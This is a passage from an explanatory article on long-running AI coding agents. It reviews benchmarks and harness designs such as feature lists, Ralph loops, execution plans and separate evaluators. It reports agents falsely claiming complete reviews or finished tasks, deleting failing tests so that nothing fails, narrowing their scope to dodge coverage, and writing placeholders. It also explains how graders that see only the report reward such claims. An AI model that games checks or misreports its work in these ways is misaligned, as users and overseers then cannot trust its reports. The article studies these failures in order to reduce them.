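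Yegge illustrates the result with a comic sketch that he insists is true to life. A new session spends five minutes reading old plans, then offers to resume work that the user abandoned two weeks earlier and told the agent to delete. The abandoned plan looks like unfinished work because the decision to drop it hasn't survived with it, so following the plan carefully means reversing the user's decision. If two plans disagree, the session's success criteria may depend on which file the agent opens.

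In *The Beads Revolution*, Yegge gives three reasons Markdown plans fail. The agent has to interpret free text before it can use it, which takes capacity away from the task. It can't query the files for, say, every task that is ready to start, so it has to piece together the state of the project from dozens of files each time. Agents also seldom update a plan as they work. This last problem isn't specific to Markdown, since an agent can just as easily fail to update a database.

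Even a correct entry may leave out what the next session needs. Gas City, a guide that promotes Beads, gives the example of a ticked box beside "Run the account backfill", a job that fills in missing data. The tick doesn't show who ran the job, which version of the code they used, or whether the job finished or only started. A new session could treat the job as finished or run it all again, and either could be wrong.

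Beads gives each fact its own field, but its records can conflict too. Yegge expected just over 180 issues in his own database and found 72. An agent had accepted another copy of the list and dropped the entries missing from that copy. The agent corrupted the database while trying to repair it, but eventually restored the list from a shared copy.

Yegge's account is useful as a heavy user's description, but he was promoting his own tool, Beads, and didn't compare it with well-kept plan files. *Agent Psychosis* calls Beads' code quality abysmal and puts its size at 240,000 lines, whereas Yegge gave about 15,000 in its first week. This criticism of Beads doesn't affect his description of the plan files.

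### A research project

The people Yegge persuaded to adopt Beads include Matt Beane, an academic who was using an agent in a research project called SkillBench. The work included reading interviews, removing personal details such as names, and following research ethics rules. Yegge writes that Beane had struggled to plan work that spanned many sessions. The agent already had a to-do file and summaries of earlier sessions.

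The claim that the agent lost context between sessions comes from the agent itself, after Beane asked it to read the documentation for Beads and explain what the tool would mean for their work. In Yegge's transcript, the agent lists this loss as a fault of the old arrangement and expects Beads to preserve the reasons for decisions. This is weak evidence of past failures because the agent had just read the product's documentation, and the transcript doesn't identify any decision it lost or step it repeated.

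Missing records might do more harm in research than in programming, because an agent can run a program to test it but has no similar test for whether a folder of interviews has been anonymized. If no record shows which interviews were anonymized in an earlier session, the agent must reread them all or assume the work is complete.

Customer service raises a similar problem, since one complaint may pass through many sessions and several members of staff. Ding and colleagues use it as an example of work in which an agent needs stored information, but they don't report a case in which a customer suffered because that information was missing.

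### When the user can't check the work

A false report of completion makes extra work for a developer. Anthropic's engineers could compare their agent's copy with the real claude.ai and see what was missing. Vasilopoulos could read logs and test the game on more than one machine. But the salon owner who asked for a booking page may have nothing to compare it with and may not be able to read the code. If the agent reports that the page is finished, she has little reason to start another session, in which the agent might have found the gap.

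She may also expect the agent to remember more than it does. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to previous conversations as if the model could see them. One user pasted in a script and asked the model to help finish the code they had been "working on earlier". When the model described the script in general terms, the user objected that the model had been supplying corrections and later insisted, "i gave you the script already". Some products bring back parts of earlier chats, so the expectation isn't always wrong. When it is wrong, the user may not repeat a requirement, and nothing in the new session shows that the requirement existed.

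The owner may not find the fault by trying the page herself. In Vasilopoulos's game, each computer's results looked correct on their own, and the error appeared only when somebody compared two machines. Similarly, if the agent never built the check that stops two people from booking the same time, the owner can still book an appointment on her phone, see it in the calendar and open the page to the public. The first people to discover the fault may be two customers who arrive for the same appointment.

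## Agents that stop too early without losing any memory

An agent can declare a job finished too early without forgetting anything. The agent in the data-compression trial, for example, stopped after recording that it had missed its targets. If agents often misjudge or misreport completion within a single session, lost records may not be the main reason that long projects end early. Several benchmarks from 2026 provide relevant evidence, though they differ in how much of the task and its history the agent still had in context when it stopped.

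### Reaching the goal and recognising it

For a job to end properly, the work has to meet the goal and the agent has to recognise that it does. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored these separately in *Done, But Not Sure*. They had 20 models control a simulated robot in virtual houses on 1,000 short tasks, such as finding an object or switching on an appliance. At each step the model received one camera image, with no signal that its last action had worked. To end a task properly, it had to submit a report, such as "success", "fail" or, when the task was to check an object's state, "on" or "open".

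Each task can be scored in two ways. The first score counts whether the house meets the goal when the task ends. The second also requires the agent to have submitted a report that matches the state of the house. The difference between the two is the share of tasks in which the agent reached the goal but didn't report it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported it correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, but InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%, a difference of 19.7 points.

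That difference arises mostly because InternVL fails to stop. It reached the goal in 399 tasks, but in 201 of them it continued until it ran out of steps. An agent that stops too early scores 0 on both measures, so it adds nothing to *W* − *B*.

Premature endings appear in a separate count of false reports. The final report didn't match the state of the house in 54.0% of GPT-5.4's tasks and 69.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The benchmark can't show whether the models badly misread the scene or used the report as a default way out.

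Forgetting explains little of this. At every step, the model received the task instruction and a history of up to 20 steps. That history covered all of the simpler tasks, which allowed 5–20 steps, but not all of the harder ones, which allowed 25–40. In one group of tasks, the agent only had to look at an object and report its state within five steps. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 73.6% of these tasks with the object's state observable, but reported the right state in only 45.6%. Some failures of this kind are formatting errors, though. One small model scored zero on the same tasks because it reported "success" or "fail" instead of the state.

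Chen and colleagues also tested whether trouble moving around caused the bad endings, by telling the agents when a path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal more often and reported nearly all of its extra successes correctly. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correct endings rose by only 0.9 points. It worked for longer and ran out of steps more often.

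### False claims with everything in the context window

Reviewing a folder of documents is closer to the work people give agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five such jobs, including vetting mathematical proofs, planning a software team's work from its backlog and auditing a billing service for security faults. In every job, all the files could fit together in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it can start).

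Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213 it didn't mention the gap, and it admitted it in only 152. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Lost memory is a poor explanation for these results. The agents could get a complete checklist by listing the folder's files with one command, and their own earlier commands showed which files they had opened. However, many agents handed part of the reading to subagents, which work in separate contexts, so Smyth and colleagues reran six of the models, once with subagents required and once with subagents forbidden. Misleading reports remained common among the incomplete reviews in both conditions. For the three GPT models, the rate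 was at or near 100% in both.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

A false report isn't quite the same as a mistaken decision to stop. An agent might decide that a sample of the files is enough and then describe the sample as the whole. That agent judged correctly how much work remained but misreported it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoided guessing what the models believed, so their figures combine the two kinds of error.

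The 67.9% figure is also not an estimate for everyday work. The researchers built large collections of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

### A full progress record without success criteria

In Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), *BABA-Bench*, the agent acts as a patient's advocate. It might have to get someone a walking frame by finding out which insurer pays, obtaining a prescription and ordering the frame from a supplier. The researchers built 47 simulated cases from real ones and ran 14 models three times on each, for 1,974 runs. The agent could take up to 150 actions and close the case at any point with a written summary.

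In 1,053 runs, the agent missed at least one required outcome. It closed the case itself in 744 of these runs (71%) and reached the action limit in 219. In nearly all of the 744, it had done some of the practical work before closing the case.

Reviewers who didn't know the model or the result then read the closing summaries and judged that 717 clearly claimed completion. Of those claims, 233 (32%) were false. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels are somewhat uncertain because the first two reviewers agreed only moderately, and others settled their disagreements.

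Most incomplete runs did not end with a clear false claim. Many summaries covered both finished and unfinished work. Some of these agents may have given up, or handed over what they had, without believing the case was complete. A count of early endings therefore overstates how often agents wrongly believe they have finished.

The agents had an unusually good record of their progress. After every action, the software rebuilt a case file in the agent's prompt, listing the facts the agent had found, their sources, the people it could contact and the results of its actions. The prompt kept only the eight latest exchanges word for word, but the agent could retrieve older ones. Vasudevan and colleagues say the design tests planning rather than memory. However, the case file did not list the required outcomes. The agent had to work out everything the patient's case needed from its initial brief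 and from what it learned along the way.

The benchmark therefore largely rules out lost progress as the cause, but not missing criteria. Every prompt listed a set of guides, one of which warned agents never to report a task complete based on a promise, but this general advice could not replace the criteria. An agent could follow it for every outcome it knew about and still overlook one it had never identified.

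### Stopping just short of hidden checks

Early stopping was less common in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, which has 46 long computer tasks, such as reproducing experiments, repairing scientific software and playing games. The researchers tested 17 models, generally with a limit of 90 minutes per task. A grading program divided each task into parts and scored part *k* from 0 to 1 as *r*ₖ. With *w*ₖ as the weight of each part, the overall score was

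*R* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ).

Only 50 of 782 runs reached the 0.95 needed to pass. Li and colleagues broke down 660 of the failures by how they ended. Time ran out in 518, and the agent stopped by itself in 124. These proportions depend on the time limit. With a longer limit, some of the 518 might have passed, and others might have ended with the agent falsely reporting completion.

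The researchers found 14 false finishes, which they define as runs where the agent stopped by itself with a score of at least 0.75 but short of a pass. At least half came from one legal task, on which seven different models stopped with scores of 0.80 to 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. This suggests that something about the task misled the agents, and that poor judgement was not the only cause.

The hidden checks may be one reason agents stop too early. They made up most of the score and used harder inputs than the visible examples, with renamed fields, missing values or damaged images. The agent's only specification was the written instruction, so it could satisfy every condition it knew of and still fall short. Li and colleagues conclude that agents overestimate completion and put too little effort into final checks. That may be right, but the agents may also have stopped early because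 they didn't know all the criteria.

The other 110 agents that stopped by themselves were further from the goal. When Kimi K2.6 stopped by itself, its average score was 0.11, and an agent with a score that low may simply have given up.

Most of these runs probably didn't overflow the context window. The average run used 9.8 million tokens over 239 rounds, or about 41,000 per round. If the conversation grew steadily, the last round would have used about twice the average, or 82,000 tokens, which many current context windows can hold. However, a harness that regularly summarised the conversation would produce similar averages, so the figures don't prove that the whole history stayed in context.

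Newer models also falsely claim success, but perhaps less often. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, then stated whether they had succeeded. A hidden program checked the result. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with the researchers' own harness and 11 of 41 in Claude Code.

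Many failed attempts hit a limit before the agent made any claim. Excluding those, the rate of false claims is 3 of 17 for Astra and close to half for Opus in both harnesses. These numbers are small, and Astra ran in Codex, so part of the difference may come from the harness. The instructions also stated the goals without the exact thresholds for success, so some false claims may have been near misses.

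### Why agents might claim too much

Smyth and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how companies train these models. After learning from a lot of text, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A grader that sees only the final report may reward a convincing account of work that the model didn't do.

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a report that the work is complete, half a point for an honest report of partial work, and nothing for a false claim that it catches. If it inspects the actual work with probability *p*, a false claim scores 1 − *p* on average, which is more than the honest report scores whenever *p* is below one half. A model trained this way could learn to leave unfinished work out of its reports. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the measure of success but not its purpose.

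The same behaviour could arise through goal misgeneralisation, even if the grader is never fooled. If the practice tasks are easy enough, the model always does the work before it reports completion. A model that has learned to finish the work then gets the same rewards as one that has learned to say the work is finished. The two would behave differently only later, on tasks long or tedious enough that finishing takes much more effort than claiming to have finished.

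Smyth and colleagues didn't test either idea. They cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI also reported that it reduced the problem by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, yet their reports were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This training evidently didn't solve the problem for long file reviews, but OpenAI's explanation could still be correct.

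A third idea is that training on short interactions teaches agents to stop early. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained this way stopped early even when they could have continued. Nobody has shown that this effect accounts for the results in these benchmarks.

Calling the final check weak describes the failure more than it explains it. In the file reviews, an agent could have compared the list of files with its own commands, but the false claims suggest that it either didn't or ignored the result. None of the benchmarks compared agents with and without a compulsory final check, so they can't show how many false claims one would prevent.

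Agents may also misjudge how much work is left. Li and colleagues infer this from the scores at which agents stopped, but a low score could equally mean that the agent gave up. A direct test would be to ask the agent at intervals how much work remained and compare its answers with the actual state of the work. These benchmarks record only what the agent claims at the end.

### Telling the two explanations apart

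Two experiments could help separate early stopping caused by lost records from early stopping caused by poor judgement. One would give the agent a perfect list of success criteria but let it judge whether its work meets them. The other would give it no list but a perfect checker, which returns only "finished" or "not finished" each time the agent tries to stop.

| The agent has | If lost records are the main cause | If poor judgement is the main cause |
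|---|---|---|
| A perfect list, and marks its own work | It works through the list, and early endings become rare | It marks unmet criteria as met, or stops with some still open |
| A perfect checker, but no list | It has to guess what is missing, repeats work and may run out of time | It usually finishes the job soon after the checker sends it back |

A perfect checker stops any false report of completion from ending the project, whichever explanation is correct. The amount of work the agent needs to do after a rejection helps distinguish the two explanations. The checker also has to withhold its reasons, because naming each unmet condition would give the agent the list.

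The file reviews are close to the experiment with a perfect list, because the agent could see from the folder what it had to cover. Yet most reviews were incomplete, and most reports on them were misleading. This suggests that the cause was poor judgement, or at least poor reporting.

However, a further test by Vasudevan and colleagues suggests that habit does not explain the early stopping. They gave two models a verified sequence of steps for each patient's case. The agent still decided when to close the case, so a habit of stopping early should have persisted. Instead, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Without the steps, Gemini left 87 of 141 runs incomplete, all of which ended before the action limit. With the steps, at most 12 of 141 could have been incomplete.

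This doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, because the agent could also use the steps as instructions for doing the work. A list containing only "the patient has a suitable walking frame" might have helped much less. The jobs also differ in how easily the agent can notice skipped work. An advocate following a sequence of steps can see that the next one is still to do, but an agent that leaves a file unopened gets no error message.

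None of these benchmarks showed the agent the hidden verdict and let it continue, so none is close to the experiment with a perfect checker. Trials with separate evaluators are closer, though real evaluators make mistakes.

### How the two problems can combine

Suppose the agent in the earlier 200-feature example has the full list, with 134 features still missing, and has a 50% chance of wrongly marking any missing feature as finished. If the errors are independent, the chance that it marks all 134 as finished is 0.5¹³⁴, which is practically zero. When only two features are missing, the chance is 25%. A list therefore makes the agent much less likely to stop too early in the middle of a project, even if it judges poorly, but helps less near the end. Without the list, the same agent might think of only two of the 134 missing features, and its chance of stopping too early would be 25%.

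The calculation assumes that the agent judges each entry separately. If it writes "all features tested" without going through the list, it makes one error instead of 134, so a longer list doesn't make a false claim of completion less likely. Many of the false claims in the file reviews were sweeping claims like this.

A session boundary can make a false claim of completeness harder to correct. While an agent is reviewing files, its context holds the commands that contradict the claim. When the session ends, the commands may be lost while the claim remains in a progress file. If the salon owner's agent writes that it has tested the booking page on a phone when it has not, it may see no reason to test the page in the next session. An agent that slightly overstates its work in every session could pass on a growing number of unfinished tasks as finished. The same bias could also lead it to end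 the project too early in any new session.

Subagents create a similar boundary within one job, because the main agent may receive a subagent's account of its work without the full record. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass such accounts on to the user without checking them. When the researchers required the Claude models to use subagents, more of the reviews covered every file, but a larger share of the incomplete ones had misleading reports. The main agent may not have learned of the gaps from the subagents' accounts. Or the subagents may have completed many of the reviews in which the agent would otherwise have admitted a gap, leaving a higher proportion of misleading reports among the reviews that were still incomplete.

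## Files that carry the goal and the progress to the next session

To address the failures in its claude.ai experiment, Anthropic had the first session write a set of files that every later session read. It called the first session's agent the "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", but they all had the same tools, system prompt and harness, and differed only in the opening user prompt.

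### How the November 2025 design works

The initializer receives the user's request and prepares the project for the sessions that follow. It writes a script, `init.sh`, that starts the application, and a log, `claude-progress.txt`, for recording what each session did. It makes a first commit, or saved snapshot, in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files. It also expands the request into a list of features. In the claude.ai project, the list had more than 200 entries, all of which started as failing. One of them, in shortened form, was:

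```json
{
  "description": "New chat button creates a fresh conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Click 'New Chat'",
    "Check for the welcome screen",
    "Check that the sidebar lists the conversation"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The `steps` field holds the success criteria for one feature, and the `passes` field holds its progress record. Each later session follows a routine:

1. The agent confirms which folder it is in, because it may edit files only there.
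2. It reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent commit messages.
3. It runs `init.sh` and tries the application's basic functions. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
4. It chooses the most important feature that still fails, and works on that one alone.
5. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would.
6. If the feature works, it changes `passes` to `true` and leaves the rest of the list as it is.
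7. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

Anthropic asked for code clean enough that a developer could start the next feature without tidying up first. According to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a write-up of a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, a new session starts as long as any feature is unfinished. The agent still judges each feature, but it no longer has to judge whether the whole project is finished, because a short script can check for entries still marked `false`.

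The browser test addressed another fault. Claude tended to mark features as complete after testing small pieces of code or sending a request to the server, and it sometimes missed that the feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic reports that performance improved dramatically once Claude could control a browser, but gives no figures. Claude still couldn't catch some bugs. For example, it couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through the tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

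The routine is slow. *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, the documentation of a third-party package that implements the same design, puts a typical coding session at 5–15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take 17 to 50 hours. The documentation suggests asking for 20–50 features to get a quicker demonstration, but this saves time partly by lowering the standard for a finished program.

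### One feature in two sessions

Suppose the agent chooses the New Chat button in its twelfth session. It builds the button and tests it in the browser. The button works and the welcome screen appears, but the sidebar doesn't list the new conversation, and the context window is nearly full. The agent leaves `passes` at `false`, commits the part that works, and writes in the progress file that the server saves the conversation but the sidebar doesn't reload.

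The thirteenth session starts with an empty context window. The agent reads the note, starts the application, confirms that the basic chat still works and sees that the entry still fails. It makes the sidebar reload after each new conversation, goes through all the steps and changes `false` to `true`. Then it commits the code and records the repair.

Without the feature list, the agent in the thirteenth session would have found a button that opens a new chat and might reasonably have considered the feature finished. Without the progress file, it would have found the fault by following the steps, but would have had to diagnose it again. The commit gives the agent a working version to return to if the repair breaks something else, and the start-up script saves it from working out how to run the program.

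The design protects less well against features wrongly marked as passing. If the agent had set the field to `true` in the twelfth session without checking the sidebar, it would have moved on to another feature in the thirteenth. The test at the start of each session covers only basic functions, so the fault could remain until a user found it. If 5% of the features marked as passing didn't work, a list of 200 would contain 10 broken features on average, but the user would still be much better off with 190 working features than with the 66 in the earlier example. Anthropic left open whether specialised agents, such as one for testing, would do better than a single general agent.

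### Why JSON, and how far it protects the list

An agent that can edit the list can make the project look complete by deleting whatever it hasn't built. Anthropic's prompt therefore told coding agents to change only the `passes` field and said that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. After some experiments, the engineers stored the list in JSON, which labels each value with a field name. They found that the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. They published no counts, and Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits.

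A strongly worded instruction can also backfire. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests*, Jesse (2026) describes a standing instruction that made the agent responsible for all tests and treated one failing test as close to failure of the whole project. When Jesse asked five sessions to explain their behaviour, four gave almost the same answer, that if there are no tests, none can fail. Jesse was paraphrasing from memory, and a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. But the same logic applies to a feature list, because an agent can make everything on the list pass by deleting the entries that fail.

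Jesse thought that blocking all edits to test files would be counterproductive. A feature list is easier to protect, because a coding agent has a legitimate reason to change only one field in it. Anthropic relied on the prompt to prevent other changes, but a script could compare the list before and after each session and reject them. JSON makes that comparison simple, which may be a better reason to choose it than how the model tends to handle JSON files.

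### The Ralph loop

Four months before Anthropic's post, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published a simpler design. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, reduces it to one line, which feeds the same prompt to a coding agent again and again:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The name comes from a naive boy in *The Simpsons*. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* later cited the method as a sign that other developers had reached similar conclusions.

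Most of the memory is in the files that the prompt points to. Before the loop starts, Huntley discusses the requirements with the model at length and then has it write specifications, one file per topic. Another file, `fix_plan.md`, lists what is still missing in order of priority. In each round, a fresh session reads the specifications and the plan, chooses the item it considers most important, builds it, runs the tests, updates the plan and commits. In *The Ralph Playbook*, Farr splits this into two prompts. The planning prompt has the model compare the specifications with the code and write only the plan. The building prompt has it do the work and update the plan along the way.

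Huntley treats the plan as disposable. While using the loop to build a programming language called CURSED, he deleted the plan several times and had the agent write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications. This fits the earlier point that a session can recover a lost progress record if it still has the criteria. The comparison may take a lot of compute, though, as Huntley's prompt allowed up to 500 subagents for it.

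The agents also made mistakes about progress even when the records were available. They would search the code for an existing feature, miss it and build it again, so Huntley told them not to assume that anything was missing. Claude tended to write placeholders, which compile but don't do the job, sometimes despite an instruction in capital letters not to. Huntley ran more rounds to find the placeholders and add them to the plan. He also had the agent write down why each test mattered, because an agent in a later session wouldn't have that reasoning and might delete the test.

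Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, changes the method by keeping one session open and feeding in the same prompt again whenever the agent tries to stop. The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the agent gives an agreed signal that the work is complete, so the agent's own judgement can still decide when to stop. Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, objects that the plugin carries a bad assumption from the second round into all the later ones. Huntley's loop drops both bad assumptions and good decisions unless they were saved to disk. Wojcik's own script uses fresh sessions with a requirements document and a progress file. If a task is ambiguous, the agent has to report "BLOCKED" instead of guessing.

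### Execution plans for Codex

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes a single document, an execution plan or "ExecPlan", that holds both the goal and the progress. A beginner should be able to complete the work with only the plan and the project's files. The plan opens with what the user will be able to do once the work is done. It also includes a timestamped progress checklist, a section for surprises, a log of decisions and the reasons for them, and instructions for testing the result.

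The success criteria have to describe behaviour that a person can observe. OpenAI's example is that a certain web address returns a certain response once the server is running. Saying that the agent added an internal component to the code isn't enough. For the salon's booking page, "two customers can't book the same time" would qualify, but "added a locking function" wouldn't.

OpenAI preferred prose where Anthropic preferred JSON, and it allows checklists only in the progress section. Prose can include the reasons behind a decision, which Anthropic's agents have to put in the progress file because a pass field has no room for them. But prose also leaves the next session more to interpret, which OpenAI tries to limit by asking for exact commands and their expected output. Neither company has published a comparison of the two formats on the same project.

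An execution plan also gives the agent more authority over the criteria. OpenAI instructs it to resolve ambiguities itself and explain its choice in the plan. An agent that didn't know whether the salon's customers could cancel would stop and report the problem under Wojcik's rule, but under OpenAI's it would decide, and the owner could object if she read the plan. The agent may later revise the decision if it adds a note explaining why. The criteria can therefore still change between sessions, but an agent that follows the instructions will record the change.

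### Issue trackers, shared workspaces and the memory tool

An issue tracker gives each task its own record. *Beads*, the documentation for Yegge's tracker, describes the tracker as structured memory that replaces Markdown plans with a network of linked tasks. An early version, *Beads Issue Tracker*, had four kinds of link. In the salon project, a link could show that the agent can't test the confirmation e-mail until the booking form exists, so a new session wouldn't start with the e-mail.

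In *Beads Best Practices*, Yegge calls Beads an execution tool, not a planning tool. Beads tracks the tasks that somebody enters, so if nobody enters one for cancellations, agents can close every issue without building that feature. The records also depend on agents using the right commands. Yegge watched which commands agents tried and made them work, which he says resulted in more than 100 subcommands (quoted in Willison, 2026).

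*Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, July 2026) extends the use of files to teams of Claude Code agents. After a restart, Claude Code can restore the lead agent's conversation and the team's task list, but not the other agents. Wang's system gives each agent a folder for its role, working notes, tasks, commitments and completed work. Only that agent may write in the folder, and other agents send it reports. After an interruption, one command starts new agents that read the folders of the old ones.

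The single-owner rule stops agents from overwriting one another's notes, but it doesn't give them a shared definition of done. One agent might finish the salon's calendar and another its e-mails, while neither is assigned to send an e-mail when a booking changes. Wang reports no benchmarks or user studies.

Anthropic's memory tool leaves the structure of the memory files to the developer and the agent. Claude can read, create, edit, rename and delete files in one folder, which the developer's software stores. A built-in instruction directs Claude to check this folder before doing anything else, to record its progress and to assume its context window may be reset at any moment. For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session write a progress log and a feature checklist. A developer who skips this step relies on the agent to decide to write down the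 criteria for success.

| Design | Success criteria | Progress record | Who may change the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feature list | Steps in each entry | Pass fields, progress file, commits | No coding agent, but only by instruction |
| Ralph loop | Specification files | Plan file, commits | The developer, and the agent when it finds a specification missing |
| Execution plan | Testing section of the plan | Checklist and logs in the plan | The agent, with a note of the reason |
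| Beads | Text of the issues | Status of the issues | Agents and developers who use the tracker |
| Agent Team Work Zone | No file set aside for them | Task, commitment and completion files | Each agent, for its own tasks |
| Memory tool | Wherever the agent or developer puts them | The same | The agent, which can also delete them |

### Measured effects

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced the memory tool together with context editing, which removes old tool results from the context window as it fills up. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, in an internal evaluation on complex search tasks, the two features together improved performance by 39% over the baseline, and context editing alone improved it by 29%. If both percentages refer to the same baseline, adding the memory tool to context editing improved performance by about 8% (1.39/1.29 ≈ 1.08).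 Anthropic didn't publish the underlying scores, the number of tasks or a result for the memory tool alone. It attributed an 84% reduction in tokens on a 100-turn search task to context editing.

These figures don't isolate the effect of stored success criteria. An agent's notes on a search task might contain its findings, the sources it has already checked or the original question, and any of these could account for the improvement.

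The evidence for execution plans concerns how long agents work. OpenAI reports that a document very similar to its published PLANS.md enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The blog post *Exec plans* describes about eight code submissions over a few days, with runs that often exceeded 30 minutes and reached about an hour. Neither source measures how much of the work was correct, so a long run may reflect steady progress or hours the agent spent repairing its own mistakes.

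### What a list can leave out

A stored list gives every session the same criteria, even when those criteria are wrong. Huntley's specification for CURSED defined one keyword twice, for two opposing purposes. He noticed only after a month, and the agents had wasted a lot of time by then. Without a written specification, different sessions might have chosen different meanings, but they wouldn't all have been given the contradiction as a requirement.

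A list can also be too vague about what it covers. AI Hero's *Tips for AI Coding with Ralph Wiggum* describes a developer who wanted tests for all of a program's commands. After three rounds, the agent reported that it had finished all the "user-facing" ones. It had decided that commands marked as internal didn't count, although the developer used them, and had excluded them from the test coverage measurement. AI Hero recommends naming the files to include, the unusual cases and the condition for stopping.

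The user can correct a written list while the agent is working, by adding an entry or setting `passes` back to `false` with a note. This could help people who don't write software. The salon owner can't find a missing feature by reading the code, but she might notice that a list in plain language has no entry for cancellations. Somebody would have to show her the list, though, and 200 entries is a lot to read. *Ralph loop*, the documentation for another implementation, recommends that a person spend fifteen minutes writing about twenty items, and describes this as the most reliable way to get a list. That is practical for a small job, but a person would need much longer to list everything claude.ai does.

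A more precise feature list leaves later sessions less to interpret, but it also requires the first session to make more decisions before anyone has tried the program. Prabaker and Wilson report that an initializer could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. They consider the full design suited mainly to new projects, unless developers adapt and test it for an existing one. With old software, the current program can supply many of the criteria. OpenAI's *Code modernization* applies execution plans to such work, with files that set out which code will change, what the new system should look like and how to check that its behaviour hasn't got worse.

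Some work doesn't divide into features. Anthropic suggested that its lessons might apply to scientific research and financial modelling, but left this for future work. In a study based on interviews, an agent could check a list entry such as "interview 14 contains no names". It would have no such test for "the analysis explains how these people learned their jobs", and the first few interviews might change what the study needed to explain. A researcher could list only the parts that are easy to check, but the agent might then finish the list without answering the main question.

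## Success criteria fixed beforehand and judged by a separate checker

An agent that works from a feature list still marks its own features as passing. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes a harness that gives this judgement to a second agent. Its engineer, Prithvi Rajasekaran (named in InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*), had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine quality, but agents also misjudged work with a checkable result.

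The separate evaluator was also a language model, and by default it tended to judge work produced by a model leniently. But Rajasekaran found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

### Sprint contracts

The harness has three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification. The specification describes the product and the broad technical design but leaves out finer details, because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built on them. A generator then builds one feature at a time, in stretches of work called sprints, and an evaluator tests the result.

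Before each sprint, the generator writes down what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator responds to the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. The generator writes no code before then. Anthropic calls the agreed proposal a sprint contract. If the specification for the salon's booking page included "customers can book a free time", the contract might require that after a customer books 10:00 on Tuesday, the page no longer offers that time to anyone else.

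After the sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would, and checks the server's responses and the contents of the database. It then grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A grade below the threshold for any one of these fails the sprint, so an attractive page can't make up for a broken booking form. The generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong.

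### The game-maker comparison

Rajasekaran gave a single agent and the full harness, both using Claude Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request. They were to build a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, an image editor, character behaviours and a mode for playing the games.

The single agent's program looked right at first, but its central feature didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to any key, because the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. The harness's planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. The harness's program produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a character could overlap with a platform and one wall was too high to jump. The harness run cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's.

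The comparison used one run of each system, judged by the person who designed the harness. The full harness also had a longer specification and a much larger budget. A single agent with the same specification, or with 20 times as much computing, might have found the broken controls too, so we can't tell how much the evaluator contributed.

The evaluator's findings are better evidence. In a later run, the harness built a music production program, and the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. The generator had handed over both features with these faults. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, since Claude can't hear.

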